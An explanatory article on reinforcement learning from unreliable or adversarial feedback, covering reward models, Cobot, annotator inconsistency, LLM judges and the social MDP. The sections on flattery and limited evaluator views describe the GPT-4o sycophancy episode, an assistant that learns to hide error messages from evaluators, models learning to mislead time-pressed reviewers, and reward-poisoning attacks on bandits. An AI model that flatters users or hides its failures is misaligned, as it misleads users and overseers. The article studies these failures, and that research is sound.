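# Reinforcement learning from unreliable human or peer feedback in multi-agent settings

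## What it means to learn from other agents' judgments

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that rates the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher numbers. In a board game, the rules determine the number. Much of what people want from software or robots has no such rule, so the number has to come from somebody's judgment. People may rate an answer or compare two summaries, or another program may recommend a move. Some of these sources are careless or biased, and some flatter or mislead on purpose. Research on unreliable feedback studies how an agent should learn when it cannot tell in advance which sources to believe.

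### States, actions, rewards and regret

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, illustrates it with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. A *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next; here it is the battery charge, high or low. An *action* is a choice open to the agent; the robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when its battery is low, recharge. The *reward* is a single number received after each step; the robot gets one point per can and minus three whenever its battery dies and someone has to rescue it. The probabilities of the next state and reward are fixed, and "Markov" means that they depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule that assigns to each state the probability of taking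 each action.

An agent that always takes the largest immediate reward can collect less over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot collects two cans a step by searching and one by waiting. Searching drains a full battery to low half the time, and searching on a low battery kills it three times in ten, for a reward of −3. On a low battery, the expected immediate reward is then 1 for waiting, 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 for searching, and 0 for recharging. But a robot that waits on a low battery stays there and collects one can a step indefinitely, while one that searches when high and recharges when low averages four cans every three steps. The agent's goal is therefore to maximize the *return*, the sum of future rewards. Usually a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 shrinks distant rewards, so that with γ = 0.9 a can three steps ahead counts for 0.81.

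A *bandit* (named after slot machines) is a problem with only one state, so the learner's actions don't change its later options. *Regret* is the reward a learner can expect to lose by not following the best policy from the start. If one lever pays out a coin with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, a learner that pulls the worse lever 30 times in 100 has a regret of 30 × 0.2 = 6 coins. A good learner tries the worse lever less and less often, so its average regret per pull shrinks towards zero. A learner that settles on the worse lever loses an average of 0.2 coins per pull, so its total regret grows linearly.

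All this takes the reward as given. Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward outside the agent, where the agent cannot change it at will, and warn that rewards must accurately indicate what the designers want. They suggest giving a can-collecting robot a negative reward when it bumps into things "or when somebody yells at it". Both penalties look the same to the robot, but the yell, unlike the bump, expresses the opinion of a person who may have misread what happened or be in a bad mood.

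An *evaluator* is a person or another program that scores, compares or comments on what the learner does. The *true reward*, written $R^*$, is what the learner is meant to maximise, while the *observed reward* is the score it receives. Regret can be measured against either one. If a bystander swaps the levers' payouts when reporting them, a learner can do very well by the reports while its *true regret*, counted in coins, grows with every pull.

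### From comparisons to a reward

People who would struggle to write an ideal answer can often pick the better of two, so reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of fitting language models to human preferences, starts from pairs of answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes its running example from PRISM, a collection of people's judgments on the output of many language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer, but the label does not record whether the reason was the correct name or the caution.

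A *reward model* is a function fitted to many such choices so that it gives every answer, including answers nobody has compared, a numerical score. What connects scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model. A book with the same title as that survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), begins with a positive "strength" $p_i$ for each item and has a judge prefer item *i* to item *j* with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r_i}$, where $r_i$ is the item's reward, gives the usual form:

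$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

If two answers have rewards of 2 and 1, the better one wins a comparison with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. The probability is the same if the rewards are 12 and 11. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons therefore reveal only differences in reward. A reward model trained on them can rank answers without indicating whether even the best one is good.

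Fitting means choosing the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. For a single pair, if 75 judgments in 100 favour answer A, the fitted reward gap between the two answers is ln(75/25), about 1.10. For a language model, a neural network called the reward model reads the question and the answer and outputs a score, and training widens the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. A second stage trains the language model itself to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying far from its earlier behaviour, because otherwise it tends to exploit errors in the reward model. Many methods treat each question as independent of the last, which makes the problem a *contextual bandit*, in which the learner sees some information before each choice but its choice has no effect on the next question.

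The Bradley-Terry model allows for random errors in judgment, which it predicts are more frequent the closer the two rewards are, but it doesn't account for systematic bias. Suppose the true reward gap between two answers is 1.10, so that honest judges choose the better one 75% of the time, but 40% of comparisons come from people who always choose the worse one. The better answer now wins only 60% × 75% = 45% of the time, and the fitted gap is ln(45/55), about −0.20. The model therefore ranks the worse answer higher, and collecting more comparisons from the same mixture of people only makes the wrong estimate more precise. A minority can reverse the ranking here because the honest judges also choose the worse answer a quarter of the time.

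### Four things another agent can supply

Comparisons are the most common form of feedback in work on language models, but there are many others. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and classifies the feedback along nine dimensions. A simpler division is enough for deciding whom to believe: feedback can be a score, a preference, a recommended action, or the source's own experience.

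A person who watches the can-collecting robot for a morning and rates it seven out of ten has given a *score*. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), which describes an interface for collecting several types of feedback, defines this type as a numerical or otherwise quantifiable judgment of one step or a whole episode. A score indicates how good the behavior was, but one person may give a seven where another would give a five. It also covers only what the robot did, so the robot has to try other things to find out whether any would have scored higher.

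A *preference* ("the second trip was better than the first") removes the private scale, but a single comparison shows only which trip was better, not by how much. The Bradley-Terry model can recover the size of the difference only by pooling many judgments, so it depends on the judges being alike.

A *recommended action* tells the learner what to do. It may be a single piece of advice ("recharge now"), a correction to something the learner has just done, or a complete demonstration. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) states the usual assumption that demonstrations are optimal under the demonstrator's own internal reward function. A learner that relies on this assumption needs a demonstrator who is competent and wants what the learner is supposed to want. A skilled demonstrator with other aims can be worse than a clumsy one with the right aims. If the learner still receives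 some true reward from the world, advice has one advantage over a score, because the learner can follow the advice and see what happens.

The fourth thing is *experience*, meaning the states, actions and rewards another agent has encountered, or just its visible behaviour. A second robot's log might record nine cans in an hour on the third floor. This is valuable because it contains no opinion to discount, so the learner can add it to its own data as if it had been there. But the log may come from a building where people drink more soda, and a forged log does direct damage because the learner treats its entries as facts.

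These forms convert into one another to some extent. *RLHF-Blender* notes that a corrected path can count as a comparison in which the corrected version beats the original. The source's errors remain after the conversion.

### Judges and co-players

Sources of feedback differ in their role as well as in what they supply. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish other agents who act as a "corruptible critic" from those who act as a co-player. Their model, the social Markov decision process, covers only the critics. In it, several evaluators, each with its own bias and noise, report on a true reward that the learner does not see in training. Such an evaluator can change what the learner believes, and hence what it does, but does not act in the environment itself.

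When an agent learns from a co-player, the model is the *Markov game*, which extends the Markov decision process to *N* agents. In each state *s* every agent picks an action, and the joint choice $(a^1,\dots,a^N)$ fixes the probabilities of the next state. Each agent *k* receives its own reward $R^k(s,a^1,\dots,a^N)$ and tries to maximise its own return. With *N* = 1 this is an ordinary Markov decision process. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021) use a version in which agents move simultaneously, see only part of the state and share no rewards. They compare it to traffic, where the other drivers may or may not be skilled and have no motive to teach.

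The difference matters in practice when two can-collecting robots share an office. A can that one robot picks up is gone for the other, so the best policy for each depends on what the other does. If the second robot recommends the third floor, the tip may be accurate, or it may serve to keep the first robot away from the fourth. When the second robot learns a better route, the first robot's estimates become outdated even if nobody has misreported anything. A learner in a Markov game therefore has to work out whether a source was wrong or the environment has since changed. The roles can also overlap, because a co-player can give scores too.

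### Cobot

*Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) describes an early attempt to learn from many people at once. The program, also called Cobot, operated in LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world that Pavel Curtis founded at Xerox PARC in 1990. Users typed speech and gestures to one another in connected rooms. Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, a busy public space that usually held five to twenty people. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, open a conversation in one of four ways, start one of two kinds of "roll call" (a local word game where users chime in to agree with a phrase), comment on the mood of the room, or introduce two users.

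Anyone present could type a command to reward or punish Cobot. The program also counted customary gestures, such as a hug or a spank, but gave them less weight. It attributed any feedback that arrived before its next action to its current action. This caused errors because Cobot also replied to people who addressed it, and users sometimes rewarded or punished one of those replies instead.

Isbell and colleagues learned a separate value function (an estimate of future reward) for each user rather than one for the whole community, and had Cobot act on a mixture of the policies it had learned for whoever was in the room. They did this partly because they had fewer than 700 training examples a month, too few for a learner to discover from scratch that it matters who is present. They also expected a handful of enthusiasts to supply much of the feedback, and did not want those people's tastes to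 determine how Cobot behaved toward everyone else in the Living Room.

Between May and October 2000, Cobot chose among nine actions 63,123 times and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one for every twenty actions. Of those users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer and 15 gave it 50 times or more. One person, "User M", gave 594 of these rewards and punishments, nearly a fifth of the total. M liked roll calls, and the policy Cobot learned for M chose them with probability 0.99. Cobot's behaviour shifted towards M's tastes when M was present and drifted back when M left. "User S" preferred remarks about the state of the room, and the policy for S chose them with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 under a uniform choice. For most users Cobot learned almost nothing, and their policies stayed close to uniform, because they had given too little feedback or had no consistent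 preference.

Meanwhile, the average reward fell, which in an ordinary experiment would mean that learning had failed. Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that novelty wore off, so a joke that pleased people in May annoyed them later, though this rests mostly on the researchers' own experience of the community. The second is that satisfied users saw no need to keep rewarding Cobot. Some data support this, since M and S both gave less feedback as the experiment went on, even though Cobot had come to match their preferences closely. Two people are thin evidence, and no one could rerun the experiment on a living community, but the problem is general. An evaluator who gives no feedback may be content, bored or absent, and a learner that counts only the rewards it receives cannot distinguish these cases.

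### What to optimise

Cobot's designers could treat each user's rewards as the truth about that user, since the task was to please the users. This doesn't work when a question has a correct answer, because an answer that names the wrong president is wrong however many people reward it. Metz and colleagues observe that when the output is a matter of taste, a single true reward may not exist.

Any rule for combining reports, including a simple average, implies a view about whose reports count and for how much, even if its designer did not intend one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling comparisons yields a single score that depends on how the designers sampled the comparisons and on the statistical model and loss function they fitted, so the score is not a neutral "human preference". If Cobot's designers had pooled all the feedback into a single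 value function, nearly a fifth of it would have come from M, because M had the free time to give it. The problem is therefore to choose the rule deliberately, by deciding what the learner should optimise when it receives reports from several sources of unknown reliability.

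## How feedback goes wrong, and how often

Evaluators' reports miss the true reward for different reasons, and a remedy for one kind of error can be useless against another. Ghasemi and Crowley write the score that evaluator *m* gives to action *a* in state *s* as

$$r^{(m)} = R^*(s,a) + b_m(s,a) + \epsilon^{(m)}$$

Here $\epsilon^{(m)}$ is *random noise*, which changes from one report to the next and averages zero, and $b_m$ is *systematic bias*, which persists across reports from the same evaluator. Laziness, flattery, hostility, a limited view of events and patchy expertise each contribute to one or both terms.

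### What averaging removes

Suppose two answers deserve 7 and 6 out of ten, and evaluators' scores scatter around those values with a standard deviation of 2. Averaging *n* independent scores divides the standard deviation by √n, so 100 scores reduce it from 2 to 0.2. Now suppose evaluators like the worse answer's confident tone and add 1.5 points for it on average. Its average score then approaches 7.5 rather than 6 as the number of ratings grows. If the noise is normally distributed, the chance that the better answer gets the higher average is as follows:

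| Scores per answer | Noise only | Noise and shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 43% |
| 25 | 96% | 19% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 4% |

Pooling scores doesn't remove the bias because all the evaluators share it. If the tone raised half the evaluators' scores by 1.5 points and lowered the other half's by as much, pooling would cancel the effect. One person's quirk therefore biases a learner that gets feedback only from that person, but is close to noise when the feedback comes from a thousand people with different quirks.

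### People who disagree, and people who contradict themselves

Human annotators often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined two datasets in which people chose between AI answers, excluding pairs where all annotators had little or no preference. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in about 39% of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of the 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2.

Some disagreement in feedback is not error. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists ambiguity, subjective interpretation and differing values among the causes of disagreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that mental health experts disagreed because they held different clinical philosophies, which averaging their scores cannot reconcile.

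Asking the same person twice gives a cleaner test. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets for people who had rated the same or very similar material more than once. In PluriHarms, people rate the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100. Ratings differed by 15 points or more, which the study counted as inconsistent, in 20% of 683 pairs from PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs from PluriHarms. The PluriHarms figure includes some pairs of requests that really did differ in harm, but one annotator gave 100 and 0 to two wordings of essentially the same request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls.

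In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt and the answer were identical both times, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of these the annotator had no opinion to report. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Survey researchers use the term *non-attitudes* for responses that people give because someone has asked.

A large enough pool of annotators would fix these inconsistencies only if they were pure noise. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated requests as 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Random answers may explain part of this, because noise near the end of a scale produces bias. Someone who answers at random about a plainly harmful request will average about 50, far below the right answer.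 Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these annotators would produce a better reward model.

### Laziness

A lazy evaluator puts in less effort than the judgment needs. One PRISM annotator gave 47 points to a reply that merely repeated the prompt, then later gave the same reply 1 point, presumably because they hadn't read it the first time. Carelessness doesn't explain most of the inconsistencies, since Ghafouri and colleagues also found them among people who passed attention checks.

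Laziness can produce either kind of error. Clicking at random adds noise, while always picking the first answer adds a bias shared by everyone who takes the same shortcut. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot study in which people checking computer programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complex inputs such as very large numbers. Nearly all of them would miss a bug that appears only with large numbers.

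Ghasemi and Crowley class lazy evaluators as adversarial, because rewarding a shortcut can penalise the right behaviour. Unlike a hostile evaluator, however, a lazy one is right whenever the shortcut happens to lead to the right answer. Their "lazy majority", in which 80% of evaluators penalise a simulated hopping robot for moving forward, is an experimental assumption rather than a measurement of how people behave.

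### Language models as judges

Many developers now have language models do the scoring. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models from nine providers, including frontier models from spring 2026, and collected about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, a set of paired answers with verdicts from human experts, the models agreed with the experts on 79% to 85% of the pairs where the experts had a preference.

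Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's κ corrects for this. If a model and the experts agree on a share $p_o$ of the pairs, and chance alone would make them agree on a share $p_e$, then $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$. A κ of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The judges' κ ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. Chance explains only part of the drop, though Norman and colleagues attribute all of it to chance. If the three verdicts (A, B or tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and 85% agreement would give a κ of about 0.78. The rest of the drop probably comes from ties, which the percentages leave out.

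The study also separates noise from bias unusually well, because Norman and colleagues ran 16 of the judges repeatedly on the same pairs and swapped the order of the answers. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, was the most repeatable of the 16, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, but it favoured one position about 69% of the time. A developer who checked only repeatability would have rated it the best judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a milder version of the same pattern, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no position bias.

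Position bias is simple to correct by asking the judge twice, with the answers swapped, and discarding verdicts that change. The concern that AI judges prefer longer answers has also faded. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between extra length and winning for every judge, though they tested only one set of instructions. Other biases are harder to correct. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews evidence of a bandwagon effect and of judges that prefer their own answers. According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), this preference extends to models of the same family and even to models that behave alike. It is hard to measure because a judge may favour its own family's answers simply because they are better.

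### Two kinds of flattery

Papers on unreliable feedback use "sycophancy" for both flattery by an evaluator and flattery by a learner. Ghasemi and Crowley define a sycophantic evaluator as one whose bias is proportional to the learner's policy, so it approves of whatever the learner already tends to do. The work they cite in support, however, is about language models that agree with users' mistaken beliefs to win approval, so the learner is the flatterer. *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) also applies the word to evaluators who follow the prevailing consensus.

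An evaluator that flatters the learner, by overrating whatever it usually does, can keep it from switching to a better option. Suppose a delivery robot can take route A, worth 5, or route B, worth 6, and the evaluator adds 2 points for whichever route the robot usually takes. A robot used to A sees scores of 7 for A and 6 for B, so it stays with A even though B is better. A robot used to B sees 5 for A and 8 for B, so it stays with B. The nearest measured case is an AI judge that prefers answers from its own model family, if a developer uses it to train a model from that family. The match is imperfect because the judge's preference stays fixed when the learner's behavior changes.

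If people tend to reward agreement, a learner that maximises their approval will learn to flatter them by agreeing, even if they don't flatter the learner. The best-documented case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

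OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

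None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the new version "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial liked it. Such trials count thumbs-up ratings, among other things, so users' preference for agreement could raise the score in the trial just as it had in training. The expert testers judged the model in a different way, and their doubts turned out to be justified.

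This is the company's own early assessment, and it includes no figures. The update also added fresher data and changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and OpenAI says the changes may have caused the problem together. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the problem came from the ratings.

### Honest evaluators who see too little

A careful, expert and honest evaluator can still reward the wrong thing if they can't see everything that happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) model an evaluator who sees only part of the agent's behaviour, forms a belief about the rest, and gives feedback based on the reward they expect given that belief.

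One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful installation is worth 6 and no attempt is worth 0. A failed attempt is worth −5 if the error message appears in the log, and −6 if the assistant hides it, because the user then has to hunt for the fault. If half of all attempts succeed, an assistant that shows its errors averages 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.5, and one that hides them averages 0.

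The evaluator sees only the log. If the installation isn't in the log, the assistant may have hidden a failure or may never have tried. An evaluator who thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure values such a log at 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2, much better than the −5 for a visible error. An assistant that hides its errors therefore appears to earn an average of 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 1.2 = 2.4, and training on this feedback teaches it to hide them. Showing errors scores better only if the evaluator thinks the chance of concealment is above 83%.

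Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The learned policy looks better to the evaluator than the truly best policy does, and the evaluator overestimates it more. An overly suspicious evaluator causes the opposite problem, *overjustification*, in which the agent gives up true reward so that the evaluator will underestimate it less. For example, if the evaluator takes a quiet log to mean that the assistant did nothing, the assistant learns to print pages of unwanted detail. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

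They prove that at least one of the two must appear whenever a policy that looks best is not the best and the best policy does not look best. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log. Let $J$ be a policy's true return and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its apparent return, and let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the average amounts by which the evaluator overestimates and underestimates it. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-$$

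The policy that looks best has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the truly best policy but a lower $J$, so its $E^+ - E^-$ must be larger. Either its $E^+$ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its $E^-$ is lower, which is overjustification. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates this condition in terms of true return. The evaluator's error must favour the worse policy by at least the difference in true return between the two policies. In the installation example, the error favours the worse policy by 2.4, while its true return is only 0.5 lower.

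The proof does not require the learner to intend deception. The gap would vanish if the evaluator reasoned perfectly and knew which policy the agent was following, but an evaluator who knew the policy would have little need for the log. Timing can also mislead evaluators. *RLHS* (2025) treats this as a separate problem, in which people rate an answer immediately and misjudge how it will later affect them.

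Wen and colleagues tested how training a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback affects evaluators who are short of time. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge a model's answer about a long passage, and 10 students ten minutes to judge a program. Before the training, the evaluators misjudged 31% of the programs and 41% to 43% of the answers, close to the 50% expected from guessing. After the training, they misjudged 46% of the programs and 48% to 59% of the answers, although the models' work was hardly more correct than before. In one set-up, the share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41% to 65%.

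A later critique, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), casts serious doubt on that rise. It reports that the training code for the reading task cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward only arguments that sounded right. With the full text and a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the misleading behaviour disappeared. When the critics used the shortened passages with the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the behaviour did not return. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests on people. The error rates before training are still a fair measure of how often hurried evaluators make mistakes, but the increase is weak evidence about ordinary training. The critics accept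 that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has happened in production systems that learned from users' ratings.

### Sabotage, and reliability that depends on the subject

A saboteur biases reports against the truth. Ghasemi and Crowley write this bias as −C·R*, where R* is the true reward, so the average report is (1 − C)·R*. With C = 0.5 the scores shrink but keep their order, with C = 1 they carry no information, and with C = 2 they are exactly reversed. A reliably reversed source is as informative as an honest one if the learner knows to flip the sign. Someone who misreports to steer the learner towards an outcome they prefer is harder to decode, because they lie only where it helps them. Ghasemi and Crowley only simulate saboteurs, so their work doesn't show how common sabotage is.

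Evaluators can also be reliable on some subjects and not on others. Ghasemi and Crowley call this the "Jekyll & Hyde" problem in their paper on social bandits, and give the example of an evaluator who is honest about arithmetic but not about politics. They let the bias depend on the context and separate contexts where it stays within a set tolerance from those where it does not. A single trust weight cannot represent this difference. Suppose an evaluator is right on 95% of arithmetic questions and 30% of political ones, and four in five questions are arithmetic. The evaluator is then right 82% of the time overall, and a learner that relies on that average will be misled about politics.

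An AI judge's reliability can vary with the task, even without any dishonesty. Norman and colleagues used κ to measure how well AI judges agreed with people's preferences on MT-Bench, where Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.47 and Minimax M2.7 scored 0.43. On JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers, Llama scored 0.28 and Minimax scored 0.72. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in models that have it, including Minimax, so the figures may differ in normal use.

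### Errors that sources share

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often AI judges make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority verdict of 100 people counted as correct. If the errors of two judges have an average correlation of φ, then *k* judges are worth

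$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

independent ones. With φ = 0.391, the nine judges were worth 2.18. As *k* grows the formula approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6, so even an unlimited supply of similar judges would not be worth three independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time.

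A judge's "error" may be a defensible minority view on items where the 100 people were split. But the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. Human panels did better, at 4.0 to 5.8 across three datasets, but the comparison is rough because Kohli estimated this from pooled answers without tracking individuals. Mixing models from different companies helped little, because each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from two companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

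Errors coincide when they have a common cause or when one source copies another. Slips and non-attitudes are mostly independent, so collecting more reports averages them out, except near the end of a scale. A single careless person or saboteur stands out from the other evaluators, but a popular shortcut or a coordinated attack does not. Enough ChatGPT users preferred responses that agreed with them to influence OpenAI's trial. Evaluators who flatter the learner all respond to the same policy, so their errors change together when the policy changes. People or models with similar training have similar gaps in expertise.

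A limited view is the clearest case of a shared error, because everyone who reads the same log misses the same events. Comparing sources can expose mistakes that only a few of them make, but the learner needs outside information, such as a fuller record or an audit, to catch a mistake that most of them share. In the installation example, a hundred evaluators who read the same log without the error output would all overrate the hidden failure, while one evaluator who could see that output would not.

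## The social Markov decision process

A social Markov decision process, or social MDP, is an ordinary Markov decision process in which the learner never sees its reward in training and hears about it from evaluators instead. Ghasemi and Crowley introduced the model in February 2026. It has six parts:

$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, R^*, \mathcal{M}, \gamma \rangle$$

The states $\mathcal{S}$, actions $\mathcal{A}$, transition probabilities $P$ and discount rate $\gamma$ are the usual ones. $R^*$ is the true reward, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of evaluators. After each step the learner receives a report from every evaluator, equal to the true reward plus that evaluator's bias $b_m(s,a)$ plus noise. A standard learner averages the reports. With *M* evaluators and enough data the noise cancels, and what the learner ends up maximising is

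$$\bar{R}(s,a) = R^*(s,a) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} b_m(s,a)$$

If the average bias is the same for every action, it doesn't change which action looks best at a given step, but it can still do harm when the agent decides how long a task lasts. Suppose a delivery robot loses a point per step and gains ten on arrival. If the evaluators add two points to every step, the robot earns a point for each step it delays the delivery.

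### Three types of evaluator

Ghasemi and Crowley classify evaluators by the form of their bias. A truthful evaluator's bias is about zero, a sycophant's is proportional to the learner's policy, and an adversary's is −C·R*. The general formula also covers an honest evaluator who sees only part of what happened, though this evaluator fits none of the three types.

Suppose a share *q* of the evaluators are adversarial and the rest are truthful. The average report is then (1 − qC)·R*, so the ranking of actions flips once qC exceeds 1. This takes a majority of adversaries when C = 2, but anything over a fifth is enough when C = 5, because each adversary exaggerates. A minority can still reverse the ranking when scores are bounded. For example, if two actions are worth 0.6 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and adversaries report 0 and 1 respectively, they reverse the average ranking when they make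 up more than a sixth of the panel.

### The "fourth dogma"

Ghasemi and Crowley reject the assumption that human feedback may be noisy but is fundamentally truthful, which in the notation above means $\bar{R} = R^*$. They call this assumption the fourth dogma of reinforcement learning, a reference to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024), which criticised three other habits of the field. The first is to model environments carefully but agents hardly at all. The second is to treat learning as a search for a solution, after which the agent can stop, rather than as continual adaptation. The third is the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal amounts to maximising a single numerical reward. Ghasemi and Crowley list the first three dogmas differently, and only the reward hypothesis appears on both lists.

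Ghasemi and Crowley doubt the people who report the reward but still accept the reward hypothesis, since their model contains a single numerical $R^*$. Abel and colleagues point out that such a number can represent preferences only if they satisfy certain axioms, including that any two outcomes are comparable. The social MDP also keeps the second habit on Abel and colleagues' list, because true regret measures the learner against one fixed best policy.

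The fourth dogma is stronger than a learner needs. An averaging learner will find the best action as long as the combined bias leaves that action with the highest average score, no matter how wrong the scores are otherwise.

### Objective decoupling

When the bias makes another action look best, the policy with the highest observed reward remains worse than the policy with the highest true reward, however long the learner trains. Ghasemi and Crowley call this *objective decoupling* and prove it for a bandit, which is a social MDP with one state.

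Let $a^*$ be the action with the highest true reward and $a_{soc}$ the action with the highest average report, and suppose that $a_{soc}$ is truly worse. Let $N(a)$ be the number of times the learner is expected to choose action *a* in *T* steps. Its regret by observed reward adds up what it loses, according to the reports, each time it chooses something other than $a_{soc}$:

$$\text{Reg}_{obs} = \sum_{a \neq a_{soc}} N(a)\,\big[\bar{R}(a_{soc}) - \bar{R}(a)\big]$$

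Each bracket is at least δ, the gap between the best and second-best average reports. The learner therefore chooses actions other than $a_{soc}$ at most $\text{Reg}_{obs}/\delta$ times in all, and spends the remaining steps on $a_{soc}$. Each of those steps costs $\Delta = R^*(a^*) - R^*(a_{soc})$ in true reward, so

$$\text{Reg}_{true} \geq \Delta\left(T - \frac{\text{Reg}_{obs}}{\delta}\right)$$

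A good learner's observed regret grows more slowly than *T*, so the fraction becomes negligible next to *T* and the true regret approaches at least Δ per step. Ghasemi and Crowley use UCB1, a standard bandit algorithm that favours actions with high average scores and gives a bonus to those it has seldom tried. Its observed regret is at most a constant times $\sqrt{T \ln T}$.

For example, let action A have a true reward of 1 and action B a true reward of 0. Two of ten evaluators report truthfully, and the other eight report the reverse. The average report is 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, so δ = 0.6 and Δ = 1. If the constant in the UCB1 bound is 1, the guarantees are as follows:

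| Steps | Most times the learner is expected to choose A | Least true regret |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36 | 64 |
| 10,000 | 506 | 9,494 |
| 1,000,000 | 6,195 | 993,805 |

A learner that ignored the reports and tossed a coin would lose only half a point per step on average. A better learner does worse here because it is more likely to find B.

Earlier work on deliberate attacks used this fact. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (2021) considers an attacker who sets the observed reward to zero whenever the learner picks any action other than the attacker's chosen one. The learner soon stops trying the other actions, so the attacker rarely needs to intervene. About log *T* interventions in *T* rounds are enough to make the learner take the wrong action a number of times proportional to *T*. Ghasemi and Crowley's eight evaluators misreport at every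 step and don't need to limit their interventions, but the counting argument is much the same.

### Ties, near-ties and other learners

The proof requires a single action with the highest observed reward. If five evaluators report truthfully and five report the reverse, both actions average 0.5 and δ is zero. Every policy then has zero observed regret, but the true regret can be anywhere from 0 to *T*, depending on how the learner breaks ties. The argument still holds if several actions tie for the highest observed reward, as long as all of them are truly worse than $a^*$.

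The guarantee takes effect slowly when evaluators are almost evenly split. With 49 truthful evaluators and 51 who reverse their reports, δ is 0.02. At 10,000 steps, the bound does not yet guarantee any loss, because the learner could have chosen A every time without exceeding the limit on its observed regret. At a million steps, the guaranteed loss is about 814,000.

When a task has many states and is split into separate episodes, the same counting applies to whole policies instead of single actions. But biased feedback can then also change which states the learner visits. For example, if biased evaluators overrate the first floor, a can-collecting robot may never go up to the third, so the honest evaluators cannot report how many cans are there.

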